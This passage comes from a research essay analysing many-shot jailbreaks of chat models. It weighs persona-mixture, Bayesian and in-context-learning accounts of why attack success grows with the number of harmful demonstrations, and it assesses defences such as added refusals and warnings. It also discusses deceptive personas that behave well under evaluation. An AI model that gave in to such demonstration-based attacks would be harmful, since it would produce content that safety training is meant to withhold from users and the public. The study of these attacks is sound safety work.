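Averaging can also produce a power law when none of the curves being averaged is one. Anil and colleagues average the NLL over many questions, and some questions may respond to demonstrations faster than others. Past the crossover, the NLL of each question is proportional to e^(−βn). Suppose that β follows a gamma distribution across questions. This is a flexible distribution for positive quantities, with a shape s, a scale θ and a density proportional to β^(s−1)·e^(−β/θ). Multiplying the density by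 e^(−βn) just replaces 1/θ with 1/θ + n. The average over questions is therefore

average of e^(−βn) = (1 + θn)^(−s).

This is the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues tried on the personality results, with no floor, an exponent of s, and a bend at around 1/θ shots.

Averaging the whole two-persona formula, rather than only its tail, gives the same exponent. With L = 8, s = 0.5 and θ = 1, the mean β is 0.5, as in the earlier example. The average NLL is 3.9 nats at 16 shots, 2.1 at 64 and 1.1 at 256, so each fourfold increase in shots nearly halves it. If every question instead has β = 0.5, the NLL at 64 shots is less than a billionth of a nat.

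In this example, 11% of the questions have a β below 0.01, and at 256 shots these account for about three-quarters of the average NLL. The exponent depends on how densely questions are concentrated near β = 0, and hardly at all on typical questions.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves a similar result for repeated independent attempts at a task. The negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b, if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems with a single-attempt success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. The proof also explains why the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B approached 100% faster than any power law. Those attacks succeeded on all 159 test prompts within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts.

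Only the mathematics of that work applies to many-shot prompts, and the averages also differ. That work averages success rates and then takes a logarithm, while Anil and colleagues average NLLs. A question the model always fails adds at most 1 to a sum of failure rates, but it can add 8 nats or more to a sum of NLLs. Such questions therefore influence the many-shot curve even more.

#### Which evidence varies

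It is hard to see why a two-persona mixture would give each question its own β. The evidence comes from the demonstrations, which Anil and colleagues drew at random from the same pool for all the questions in a test. If β varied between demonstrations instead, the strong and weak ones would average out within each prompt. With gamma-distributed evidence from n independent demonstrations, the average of e^(−total evidence) is (1 + θ)^(−sn), which is still exponential in n. For s = 0.5, θ = 1 and 64 demonstrations, this average is about 2 in 10 billion, compared with 12% when β varies between questions.

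The variation must therefore come from the final question. A demonstration about fake reviews might be strong evidence that the speaker would help with a phishing email but weak evidence that the same speaker would help with a weapon. That is plausible, but it requires personas who comply with some kinds of request and not others, so two personas, one who always complies and one who always refuses, can't produce the variation.

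Plotting the curve for each question separately would directly test whether averaging produces the power law. If it does, the individual curves should drop sharply at different points, and only their average should look straight on logarithmic axes. If the individual curves are already straight, averaging isn't the explanation.

With averaging, a developer who only lowered a persona's prior would raise only the intercept of the curve. For example, doubling L from 8 to 16 multiplies the height of the averaged curve by about 2.8 at large n and leaves its exponent unchanged. The two-persona mixture doesn't produce a straight line, and the same change would instead delay its crossover from 16 shots to 32.

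### A continuous range of personas

Personas can vary as well as questions, and the model's prediction is then an average over personas. Suppose that personas differ only in how often they give the bad answer, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first, and that the context contains n bad answers in a row. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next answer is also bad is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 50% with no demonstrations, 91% with nine and 99% with 99. The corresponding NLLs are 0.69, 0.095 and 0.01 nats, and for large n they fall as 1/n.

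So an exact Bayesian mixture can produce a power law without any discount and without averaging over questions, because the personas' rates of misbehavior extend up to 100% with no gap. However many bad answers the context contains, personas that misbehave slightly less than always remain plausible, and the uncertainty about them shrinks slowly.

This mixture gives an exponent of 1, as do Anil and colleagues' two simplified attention mechanisms. Measuring an exponent of 1 would therefore not show whether the curve comes from inference about speakers or from the arithmetic of attention. Other priors give other exponents. For example, the exponent is above 1 if the prior gives a persona that always misbehaves its own weight, in addition to a smooth range of personas that are nearly as bad.

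Exponents below 1 require a stranger prior, whose weight must shrink extremely fast as the rate of misbehaviour approaches 100%. One such prior reproduces 8·n^(−0.5) almost perfectly from a few shots onwards, but it gives personas that misbehave at least 61% of the time a combined weight of about 1 in 10^57. Villains are much more common than that in the models' training text, and safety training seems unlikely to suppress them so thoroughly when a few hundred examples can bring them back.

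Each persona in this calculation is only a rate of giving one kind of answer, so the same algebra would apply to uncertainty about a labelling rule. The calculation shows that mixtures can fit many curves, so a fit is weaker evidence about whether a model contains personas.

### Fitting a Bayesian law to real curves

Arora and colleagues avoid the inconsistency in the simple two-persona formula by letting both hypotheses produce the demonstrated kind of reply. Let P be the probability of such a reply under the hypothesis that matches the demonstrations, and Q its probability under the alternative. The probability of another such reply after n demonstrations is then

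[ρ·P^(fn+1) + (1 − ρ)·Q^(fn+1)] / [ρ·P^(fn) + (1 − ρ)·Q^(fn)].

With f = 1, this is exactly Bayes' rule. The factor f, which they call efficiency, lets a demonstration count as more or less than one observation, so the evidence per shot is f·log(P/Q).

The researchers first tested the law on data they knew came from a mixture. They trained small models on symbols generated by five random processes, each used equally often. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be, and longer examples gave a higher efficiency. But even with a known mixture, three formulas that don't come from Bayes' rule described the full curves at least as well as the Bayesian law, with errors of about 2.7% compared with 2.8%.

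The Bayesian law forecast better from the first 5% of a curve, with an average error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the power law. That advantage disappeared when the laws were fitted to the first 10%, with average errors of 4.4% for the Bayesian law and 4.2% for the power law.

The number of adjustable parameters in a formula can matter more than how the formula was derived. The version of the Bayesian law in that comparison sets some of the probabilities equal to limit the number of parameters. Without that restriction, the law fitted full curves better, but its error when forecasting from the first 5% rose to 18%, the worst of all the formulas tested.

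The formulas did about equally well on the seven Gemma and Llama models. The Bayesian law had an average error of 16.3% and the power law 16.8%, a gap due entirely to one of the 42 cases, Gemma 7B on harmful requests. The logistic curve, which has no Bayesian derivation, had the smallest average error, and its advantage over the Bayesian law was statistically significant.

An account based on personas should fit the personality tests best. Across the 21 combinations of a model and a personality test, the Bayesian law had a smaller error than the plain power law in 10 and a larger one in 11. The bounded power law, which has slightly more adjustable parameters, had a smaller error than the Bayesian law in 19. This is some evidence against a mixture of two hypotheses, but not against mixtures in general, because averaging over different values of β gives the bounded power law.

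For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the fitted efficiency f was between 0.03 and 0.07 on the harmful requests and the three personality tests, so each demonstration counted for only a few hundredths of an observation. On true-or-false questions about well-known people and things, f was 0.22. These values are rough, because a change in Q can partly offset a change in f. But they are consistent with the earlier argument that two hypotheses can't give a gradual fall from a high start unless the model updates much more cautiously than Bayes' rule requires.

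Arora and colleagues argue that the toy attention mechanisms proposed by Anil and colleagues can't be the real ones, because those mechanisms imply a plain power law, but curves that flatten at both ends fit the data better. The flattening is weak evidence against the mechanisms, and equally weak evidence for personas. Every real curve has to flatten at the left-hand end, because the NLL with no demonstrations is always finite, and a simplified mechanism could still be right about what happens after that.

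### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Theory gives a good reason to expect something close to Bayesian updating in a base model. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers trained on sequences for which a random process first picks a source, which then generates the text. The prediction that minimises the training loss at every position is a mixture of the possible sources' predictions, weighted by Bayes' rule. A transformer with unlimited data and capacity and perfect training would make exactly that prediction.

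Text on the web arises in a roughly similar way, with an author for each document, so this is probably the best argument for treating a language model as a mixture of speakers. But the exact result covers only the ideal case. Baker and colleagues report that the mixture is a good approximation in artificial settings such as linear regression from in-context examples. A chat model has also had safety training, which has a different objective.

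*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides prediction error into a "Bayes gap", the distance between the trained model and the best possible Bayesian predictor, and a posterior variance, the uncertainty that even the best predictor still has about the task. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the model, and it shrinks as the context grows. A falling many-shot curve could reflect either part. Researchers can separate the two parts with artificial data, where they can calculate the ideal prediction, but not with a real chat model, because nobody knows the right prior over everything on the web.

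Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning, but they decline to say that language models are Bayesian because other formulas fit equally well. They also note that the theoretical proofs concern toy models much simpler than natural language, and that current models may not be able to do exact Bayesian reasoning over web-scale text, even if their behaviour approximates it.

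Averages can make a model look more Bayesian than its individual answers are. For example, averaging over random orders hides real models' sensitivity to the order of examples, a sensitivity that a mixture of personas with fixed rates of misbehaviour would not have. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over 100 random sequences of demonstrations, and they compare the result to research on people, whose individual judgements may be poor while the average is close to optimal. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) draws a similar distinction.

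A stricter test would measure the evidence from each demonstration in advance instead of fitting it to the curve. On the personality questions, researchers could instruct a model to speak as a given persona and record the probability of each answer, then do the same with the usual assistant. If an answer has a probability of 90% from the persona and 30% from the assistant, a strict mixture implies that demonstrating it adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the log odds of the persona over the assistant. Adding up these values would predict the whole curve with only the prior left to fit. The exponent could not be adjusted to make a failed prediction fit, so a successful one would be much better evidence for personas than any of the existing fits.

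## Whether the simulator view predicted the results in advance

Before Anil and colleagues published their many-shot results in April 2024, writers who held the simulator account had already forecast that enough text in the context would overcome a chat model's safety training. That is roughly what happened, though they did not expect the results to follow a power law. They were wrong that one bad line would cause a sudden and permanent change, which was the forecast that depended most on the idea of a character.

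The main sources for judging whether the simulator view predicted the results are the September 2022 essay that named it, Nardo's March 2023 essay and an April 2023 mathematical paper.

### What the 2022 essay left open

In the 2022 essay, a new prompt replaces one persona with another, and a persona can disappear because the scene has changed. The essay also describes how researchers got correct answers from GPT-3 by giving it a list of correctly answered questions and letting it predict how the list would go on. A many-shot jailbreak uses the same method with a list of harmful answers.

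The essay does not predict what happens as the list of examples in a prompt grows. It describes the ideal predictor as doing exact Bayesian inference on the prompt. That would determine how its predictions change with each added example if the prior and the strength of the evidence were known, but the essay gives no figure for either. Its author thought that lists of examples were often unnecessary and that researchers paid too much attention to them.

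"Simulators" covers little about safety training because it concerns models trained only to predict text. Near the end, it lists topics for later work, including how far reinforcement learning from human feedback would make a model depart from simulation. The list also notes that nobody knows how a powerful simulator would interpret prompts unlike its training data. Giving a safety-trained model two hundred invented exchanges raises both questions, so the essay predicted neither the success nor the failure of many-shot jailbreaks.

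### Nardo's opposite personas

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo makes the much bolder claim that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite trait. The title refers to Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's Mario games, and his villainous counterpart Waluigi.

The essay's example is a dialogue in which a character called Bob says that he hates croissants. Bob may mean it. He may also be a croissant lover in hiding, as he would be in a story about a country with a breakfast tyranny. A model that continues the dialogue has to give some weight to both. Nardo offers three reasons why the second Bob gets a substantial share:

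- Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them. A forum that bans a topic probably has users who want to discuss it.
- Describing a character takes a lot of information, but describing the opposite character takes only a little more, because the traits stay the same and only their signs change.
- Stories that introduce a hero usually go on to introduce a villain with the hero's traits reversed.

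The claim that training makes the opposite behavior easier to elicit is, taken literally, wrong for harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that a base model complied with most harmful instructions without any jailbreak, while its safety-trained version nearly always refused. Nardo's second reason supports a weaker claim, that the opposite persona is easier to reach than an unrelated persona of similar complexity. The many-shot experiments didn't test this weaker claim.

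#### Why one line should be enough

Nardo also argues that the change from good persona to bad is sudden and permanent. A villain can pretend to be a hero indefinitely, so polite replies never rule out a villain, but a single villainous line rules out a sincere hero, who would never say it. Because every reply carries some risk of such a line, Nardo concludes that a long enough conversation would eventually switch to the bad persona and stay there.

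A commenter on the essay gave a numerical example of this. Suppose Luigi always says A, while Waluigi says A or B with equal probability. Each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, but a single B reduces them to zero. Nardo relates the asymmetry to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence that text from one source provides against another. When Luigi speaks, each line provides 0.69 nats of evidence against Waluigi. When Waluigi speaks, the average evidence against Luigi is infinite, because Luigi could never have said B.

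The commenter argued that the conclusion doesn't follow. If the two personas start equally likely, each A makes Waluigi less probable, and the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%. Nardo conceded that this was probably right.

Other readers defended the argument by pointing out that a model can use only a limited amount of text. If it can use only the last ten lines, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, and the chance that the next line is a B never falls below about 1 in 2,000, so a B will come eventually. But that minimum chance of a B shrinks rapidly as the model can use more text, and with twenty lines it is about 1 in 2 million. If this defence is right, long context windows should make spontaneous collapse much rarer.

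Nardo eventually withdrew the claim that collapse is inevitable, but still held that the weight of good personas can grow only slowly, while a bad persona can take over in a single token and remain. Another commenter thought that even the claim about bad personas was too strong, since some stories, though less common, have a character who goes from good to bad and back again.

#### How the forecast fared

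A many-shot prompt directly tests the one-line claim, because every demonstration is a line that a well-behaved assistant would not write. The attacker writes these lines, but on the simulator account they should count as much as the model's own. Yet one bad line did not cause a collapse. Four demonstrations had almost no effect on Claude 2.0's answers to harmful requests, and even insults took around eight demonstrations to elicit 50% of the time.

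Nardo's later comments contain a possible defence. Each hidden persona that survives training may have its own trigger phrase, and the demonstrations may not have included the right one. This exception makes the forecast very hard to refute, because a missing trigger could explain any failed jailbreak.

Nardo's claim that a chatbot's collapse into bad behavior is permanent held up no better. The evidence for it was conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned rude in several of them and never became polite again. People mostly share conversations that go wrong, and one commenter suspected that the examples of quick collapse were cherry-picked. In later tests by Chen and colleagues, adding a single refusal made many-shot attacks much less successful.

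The forecast that safety training would leave the bad persona in place has a better record. Nardo argued that a deceptive persona gives good answers while evaluators are watching, so training rewards it along with the sincere one. A critic replied that training strengthens a persona only if it produces some of the rewarded text, and asked how training would strengthen deceptive personas relative to sincere ones. Nardo offered an analogy, in which someone kills the misbehaving members of a population and the rest learn to hide, but did not explain how this would happen in a network's weights.

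Many-shot jailbreaks show that misbehaviour survives training, but not that it survives by deception, because they would also work if training had only made the misbehaving persona improbable. Survival was also not much of a prediction in March 2023, since successful jailbreaks of ChatGPT were already common on Twitter, as Nardo noted.

The readers also disagreed about whether the simulator account has any implications for chat models. One pointed out that others on the same forum said reinforcement learning stops a model from being a simulator, in which case reinforcement learning should also eliminate the Waluigi effect. Nardo thought that trained models still simulate. The 2022 essay had left that question open, so the forecast depended on Nardo's assumption as well as on the simulator account.

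### A theorem about the length of a prompt

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treated a model as a mixture of personas, an idea for which they cite Andreas and Nardo. They proved that if a model has any probability of showing a bad behaviour, and the bad part of the model is distinct enough from the rest, some prompt will bring the behaviour out.

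Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. A model's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it might write next. The model is a mixture of a bad persona with prior ρ and a good one with prior 1 − ρ. Each sentence generated by the bad persona must provide, on average, more than β nats of evidence for that persona over the good one, whatever text came before.

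The proof takes only a few steps. If the average sentence from the bad persona provides more than β nats, at least one possible sentence does too. Put that sentence in the prompt. The condition holds after any text, so a second sentence with the same property must exist, then a third. After n sentences the total evidence exceeds nβ, and the odds against the bad persona, which started at (1 − ρ)/ρ, have shrunk by a factor of at least e^(nβ). Once those odds are tiny, the model behaves almost exactly as the bad persona would. To bring its average score to within ε of the bad persona's, a sufficient length is

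n = (1/β)·(log(1/ρ) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

With ρ = 1/1,000, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, this length is about 21 sentences. If better training makes the bad persona a thousand times rarer, so that ρ is one in a million, the length rises only to about 35, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ. Each tenfold cut in ρ adds the same number of sentences, here between four and five.

The paper changed between versions, so the date of each part matters. In the April 2023 version, the theorem states only that the length depends on log(1/ρ), log(1/ε) and 1/β. The exact expression above comes from a proof in a later version. The experiments on Llama 2 must also be later, since Meta released that model in July 2023. The main text of the April version contains no experiments, so any prediction in it has to come from the mathematics.

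#### Lengths that are safe and lengths that are not

Wolf and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the length of a harmful prompt. If no sentence can shift the log odds by more than c, a prompt needs at least roughly log((1 − ρ)/ρ)/c sentences to do serious damage, so limiting prompt length would keep the model safe. From a rough measurement on Meta's LLaMA models, they estimate that c is about ten times β. In the example above, c would be 5, and the bound would guarantee safety for prompts of about one sentence. The theory guarantees that a jailbreak succeeds only from 21 sentences, so it is compatible with a jailbreak first succeeding at any length between 1 and 21.

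A fixed message that encourages good behaviour extends the safe range in proportion to its length, but when c is ten times β, a hundred sentences of encouragement guarantee protection against only about ten more sentences of attack.

In an ordinary conversation, a refusal by the assistant becomes part of the context and makes further refusals more likely, so an attacker needs more text than in a single prompt. A many-shot prompt contains no such refusals, since the attacker has written both sides. A later experiment with one added refusal showed that the theory's specific prediction about refusals was right. The theory is also inconsistent with Nardo's account, because if no sentence can shift the odds by more than c, no sentence can eliminate a persona for good.

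#### Two opposite effects of training

Because of the logarithm, safety training should delay an attack only modestly. But Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that training increases β. A model that has learned to separate good behaviour from bad may treat each bad sentence as stronger evidence about who is speaking. In the example, training might cut the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million and also double β from 0.5 to 1. The model would then behave better when nobody is attacking it, but the sufficient length of an attack would fall from 21 sentences to about 18.

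They present this as an open conjecture, and it may be correct. But it weakens the forecast about training, because the theory now fits either a longer or a shorter threshold unless someone measures β separately.

#### The shape the theorem implies

The mixture in the theorem is equivalent to the two-persona model, so it implies the same S-shaped curve rather than a power law. The curve's turning point is at around log(1/ρ)/β sentences. A later version of the paper derives this curve.

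The S-curve is also steeper than Claude 2.0's measured success rates, because a constant β doesn't allow later demonstrations to have less effect than earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues note in a footnote that the evidence per sentence could instead shrink as a power of the prompt's length, and they show in an appendix that the theorem still holds. If the n-th sentence provides β/n^η nats, with η between 0 and 1, the total grows in proportion to n^(1−η). Bigelow and colleagues fitted an expression of this form to real models about two years later. But Wolf and colleagues had introduced it only to show that their assumption could be relaxed. They didn't say that real models would behave this way or suggest a value for η, and the resulting NLL still eventually falls faster than a power law.

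### The estimates and the measured shot counts

With estimates of ρ and β, the theorem would give a number to compare with experiments. In the later version, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/ρ) is between 18 and 30 for safety-trained Llama 2 models, and β between 5 and 20 per sentence. The bad personas would then have priors between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. Even with priors this low, dividing log(1/ρ) by β puts the turning point between one and six sentences.

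The many-shot experiments needed far more text. Claude 2.0 was still giving acceptable answers to many harmful requests after 205 demonstrations, which averaged about 340 tokens each. The whole prompt must have had well over a thousand sentences, so counting sentences instead of demonstrations makes the disagreement worse.

This doesn't refute the theorem, since the two sets of numbers differ in nearly everything else. The models came from different developers. The estimates concern attitudes and opinions, which a model can express in one sentence, while the harmful requests were for content that developers had specifically trained Claude to withhold. β also measures everything that distinguishes two sources of text, including subject and style. A sentence can therefore be very strong evidence that the text comes from one source without revealing much about whether the speaker would help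 with a crime.

The personality tests match more closely in subject. They took about 128 shots, but the answer in each shot was only a yes or a no. A one-word answer might provide only about 1 nat, far less than the estimates for a full sentence, so a turning point at tens of shots would be unsurprising. To make a real comparison, researchers would have to measure ρ and β on the same model, questions and demonstrations as the curve.

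### The rival account's record before 2024

No comparable essay or theorem applied general in-context learning to jailbreaks, but there were older measurements of how models learn from context. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had reported in 2020 that a model's loss falls as a power law of a token's position in the context. The GPT-3 paper, published the same year, reported that accuracy rose more steeply with added examples in larger models. Anyone who regarded refusal as another learned habit could have combined the two findings and expected it to change smoothly with added examples, roughly as a power law, and faster in larger models.

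Nobody seems to have published a forecast of these results for harmful requests. The closest is *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (October 2023), which presents demonstrations as a way to raise or lower a model's safety across many kinds of task.

The older findings also provide no basis for predicting whether examples in a prompt would overcome a trained refusal, because they come from models trained only to predict text. Wei and colleagues addressed safety training in 2023, without using personas. They argued that refusals would keep failing as models grew because safety training covers only some of what a model can do.

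### The scorecard

The table compares each source with what researchers found later. "Right" means the source stated or clearly implied the result, and "silent" means it implied nothing definite. The entries for general in-context learning are what a reader could have extrapolated from work published before 2024.

| Later result | 2022 essay | Nardo | Wolf and colleagues | General in-context learning |
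|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour grows likelier with more context | Silent | Right | Right | Right |
| No length has proved safe | Silent | Withdrawn | Right so far | Silent |
| Training moves the threshold without removing it | Silent | Half right | Right, but hedged | Silent |
| The change is gradual | Silent | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| A refusal can reverse it | Silent | Wrong | Right | Right |
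| NLL falls roughly as a power law | Silent | Silent | Wrong | Right |
| Harmless tasks show the same form | Silent | Silent | Silent | Right |
| Larger models have larger exponents | Silent | Silent | Silent | Partly right |

The entry "Right so far" is generous, because the theorem guarantees only that some prompt works at some length. An attack that fails at 205 shots can't refute the theorem, since a longer or different prompt might succeed. In the entry's favour, the effect has appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore regard it as a general phenomenon of language models that are large enough and have long enough context windows.

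Anil and colleagues found that training raised the curve's starting point, as a lower prior would. Arora and colleagues used further training to suppress an ability in small models, then restored it with examples. Nardo correctly expected misbehaviour to survive training, but wrongly expected training to make it easier to elicit. The logarithm in the theorem may also understate the effect of training. Doubling log(1/ρ) roughly doubles the length that Wolf and colleagues' formula requires, whereas doubling the intercept of a power law with an exponent of 0.5 quadruples the number of shots needed.

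The last row gets only "partly right" because the GPT-3 result concerned accuracy instead of NLL, and because Anil and colleagues fitted a single exponent for all model sizes in their harmless tests. The table has no column for the Bayesian formula that Arora and colleagues fitted to many-shot curves. They published it in October 2024, six months after the results, so it explains data that were already known.

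The table's column for general in-context learning was reconstructed after the results were known, which makes correct predictions easier, so counting entries would give that account too much credit. The pattern still counts against the simulator account. Both accounts predict growth with context, the most successful forecast, so it favours neither. They disagree on how gradual the change is and whether it follows a power law, and general in-context learning did better there. The simulator account has the advantage on safety training, about which general in-context learning made no prediction, but Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another route within months.

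### Whether the theorem belongs to the simulator account

The simulator account's record of advance predictions contains little besides Nardo's mistakes unless it includes the theorem by Wolf and colleagues. The historical case for including it is good. Wolf and colleagues say that earlier writers had intuitively proposed a mixture of personas as an explanation, and that such observations inspired their own mixtures. They also describe the jailbreaks of early 2023 as users making ChatGPT act as a malicious persona. The simulator account seems to have helped produce a theorem that its proponents hadn't stated themselves.

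The logical case is weaker, because the proof doesn't require the components to be personas. It works for any two distinguishable sources of text, including a habit of complying and a habit of refusing. Wolf and colleagues adapted it from earlier theoretical work on in-context learning by Wies and others, so the mathematics belongs at least as much to the rival account. Wolf and colleagues also describe their division into components as one choice among several and leave to later research whether real models divide up this way.

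An appendix reports that in LLaMA models, the internal representations of text form separate clusters for good and bad examples of a behaviour. This is some evidence that the models represent a speaker, but a model that only distinguished polite sentences from rude ones would show such clusters too.

Another of their theorems comes closer to depending on personas. It divides the model into many personas, each with its own combination of behaviours, and shows that calling up one specific bad character can take less text than making the model worse in general. A prompt can call up even a very rare character quickly if the model learned it well in training, because each sentence in that character's voice is strong evidence for it. The proof would work for any set of distinct components, but only the simulator account gives a reason to expect those components to be recognisable characters. The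 forecast is therefore more about role-play than demonstrations. Testing it requires comparing a prompt that evokes a vivid character with an equally long prompt of general misbehaviour, which the many-shot experiments of 2024 did not do.

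## Whether demonstrations teach a character or a pattern

To tell a character from a pattern, researchers can ask the model about something the demonstrations didn't cover. The demonstrations should affect the answer only if they gave the model a new persona, rather than a pattern to copy. But a model can also learn a general rule, such as "answer every request" or "recommend the extreme option", which can affect nearly as wide a range of answers as a character would.

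### Demonstrations on other topics

Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 harmful requests about deception after demonstrations on other subjects. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with demonstrations of deception.

The success of the varied demonstrations rules out the simplest kind of copying, because no example in the context showed how to answer a request about deception. But the full recovery may be specific to deception. When the team ran the varied version on all four categories, success was lower in most of them, though it still rose with the number of demonstrations.

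If a model uses Bayesian inference to work out which character it is playing, the variety of the demonstrations should matter. Suppose the model contains three personas: one who refuses all harmful requests, a bigot who argues for discrimination but refuses other harmful requests, and an accomplice who helps with anything. The bigot has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the accomplice 1 in 100,000. Both would write discriminatory replies, so demonstrations of such replies rule out the refuser but leave the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of the bigot. The chance of help with deception stays at about 1% no matter how many of these examples the prompt contains. If the prompt also includes one example of help with fraud, which the bigot would give one time in 10,000, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the accomplice, and the chance of help with deception rises to about 99%.

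The arithmetic gives the same numbers if we keep the priors but replace the bigot with the rule "argue for discrimination when asked" and the accomplice with the rule "answer every request". The topic-mismatch result therefore shows that the model learned something general, but not whether it learned a compliant character or a rule of compliance.

The failure of the narrow demonstrations counts slightly against one version of the persona account. If prejudiced essays had elicited a generally malicious character, as insecure code seems to have done in the training experiments on emergent misalignment, Claude 2.0 should have become somewhat more likely to help with deception. The attack's success rate shows no sign of this, though the NLL might have fallen.

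The form of the answers may also explain the failure. In the study's sample replies, the discrimination answer is an argument in prose, while the answers in the other three categories are numbered steps. Demonstrations of prejudiced argument may teach the model to write an argument when the request calls for a plan.

Zhang and colleagues account for the advantage of variety in the Bayesian formula by subtracting a redundancy penalty from the log odds of harmful behaviour. The penalty grows with every pair of similar harmful demonstrations. They tested the effect of variety with eight harmful demonstrations drawn from one, two, four or eight categories. The table gives success rates for text-only attacks on three of their seven models.

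| Model | No demonstrations | 1 category | 2 categories | 4 categories | 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21% | 44% | 50% | 53% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 26% | 31% | 36% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19% | 28% | 37% | 40% | 44% |

The demonstrations also contained adversarial alterations, so these levels are not comparable with those for Claude 2.0. The upward trend agrees with the formula but is a weak test of it, because the formula assumes that redundancy falls as the number of categories grows, and redundancy was never measured separately. Covering more categories also makes it more likely that one of them resembles the request, which would help even a model that only copies similar examples. Anil and colleagues ran a cleaner test by leaving out the target's own category.

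### Changing the labels

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, demonstrations are evidence about the assistant, so it should matter whether the assistant is the one giving the bad answers. Anil and colleagues tested this on the insult questions by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept of the power law but left the exponent about the same. Insults also seemed to become more likely, possibly because safety training hadn't covered the unfamiliar formats.

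Swapping the labels is the most informative change because it puts the insulting replies under the user's label. The attack still worked, even though those replies, taken literally, are evidence that users are rude and no evidence about the assistant.

One explanation is that the model infers from the conversation who is playing the assistant. To look for this inside the network, the team computed the average difference between the network's activity at the user and assistant labels across 1,000 ordinary conversations. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the internal representation of each new label came to resemble that of the role it stood for. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, an order absent from the model's training, and the representations started out reversed.

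These were ordinary chats, so the analysis doesn't show that the same process causes the insults. If the same process does cause them, "the assistant" in the persona account has to mean whoever answers the questions, whatever the label, which is a reasonable adjustment. In the mixture model, changing the labels would then change the prior of the rude persona but not the evidence per shot. General in-context learning explains the result equally well. On that account, safety training ties politeness partly to the familiar labels, while the pattern in the examples is the same under any labels.

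Two other facts limit what the result can support. The NLLs in this test range only from roughly 120 to 140 nats, so moderately different exponents would be hard to tell apart. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, invented role markers nearly stopped the attack on harmful requests, so labels matter a great deal in some models or for some kinds of request.

### Twenty refusals and a warning

Anil and colleagues tried to protect Claude 2.0 from prompts with 205 harmful demonstrations. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%. A warning that the question might be a trick, placed before the demonstrations and again after the request, reduced it from 61% to 2%.

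The study's main text attributes these figures to requests about deception, while its appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the main experiment with 205 shots, success averaged 59% over the four categories, which is much closer to 61% than the 73% for deception is.

Counting examples is enough to explain the effect of the refusals. Average success in the main experiment was 46% at 128 shots and 59% at 205, so removing 45 demonstrations would lower it by roughly seven points, as the refusals did. Each refusal therefore offset a little over two demonstrations.

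Counting examples cannot explain the warning's effect. In the main experiment, average success was about 2% at 16 shots, so the short warning reduced success as much as removing nearly 190 of the 205 examples. Measured in log odds, its effect was about 15 times that of the 20 refusals.

Position may account for part of the difference. The refusals were as far from the request as possible, while half of the warning came right after it. Chen and colleagues got a large effect from a single refusal placed after the request. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that position matters. Averaged over their seven models, four harmful demonstrations raised the success of text attacks from 23% to 42%, and mixing in four harmless ones lowered it only to 37%. In a separate test of defences on Qwen3-VL-8B, they added eight harmless demonstrations, which their method places immediately before the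 request, and success fell from 53% to 36%. The number of harmless examples differed too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But if position does matter, a mixture of personas with fixed habits is wrong in that respect, because it gives the same answer for any order of the examples.

A defender of the simulator account can treat the warning as very strong evidence about the speaker, since an assistant who has just heard about a trick is likely to be careful. But the account doesn't specify in advance how strong that evidence is. Nardo's point that rules tend to appear near examples of people breaking them also suggests the opposite result, since the warning came with 205 such examples. A simpler explanation is that developers train chat models to follow instructions, and the warning was an instruction.

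The result also counts against Nardo's claim, in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, that a single villainous line makes the good persona "permanently vanish". The prompt contained 205 villainous replies, but with the warning Claude 2.0 gave acceptable answers 98% of the time. Half of the warning came before these replies, so it may have kept the good persona from vanishing rather than brought it back, but either would contradict Nardo's claim.

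There are two ways to defend the claim. In the discussion under the essay, one participant suggested that a chatbot that goes back to refusing may still be the bad persona, pretending again. That would protect the claim from any evidence about behaviour. The second defence comes from Nardo, who conceded that some good characters might only be posing as bad ones but guessed that their weight was small. However, later evidence can raise a small weight again as long as it is above zero.

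### Reckless advice that spreads

Harmless questions on unrelated subjects are a better test of character, because a model that had only learned to answer every request would answer them as usual. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples of bad behaviour in the context can produce emergent misalignment without further training. They explain it as a conflict between staying safe and following the context.

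Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested what causes the effect. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. They used ten separate sets of examples for each subject. In one condition, the bad answers were presented as demonstrations, each following the question it answered, and the prompt ended with a space for the next reply. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents. A second language model scored each reply and counted it as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly at odds with human interests.

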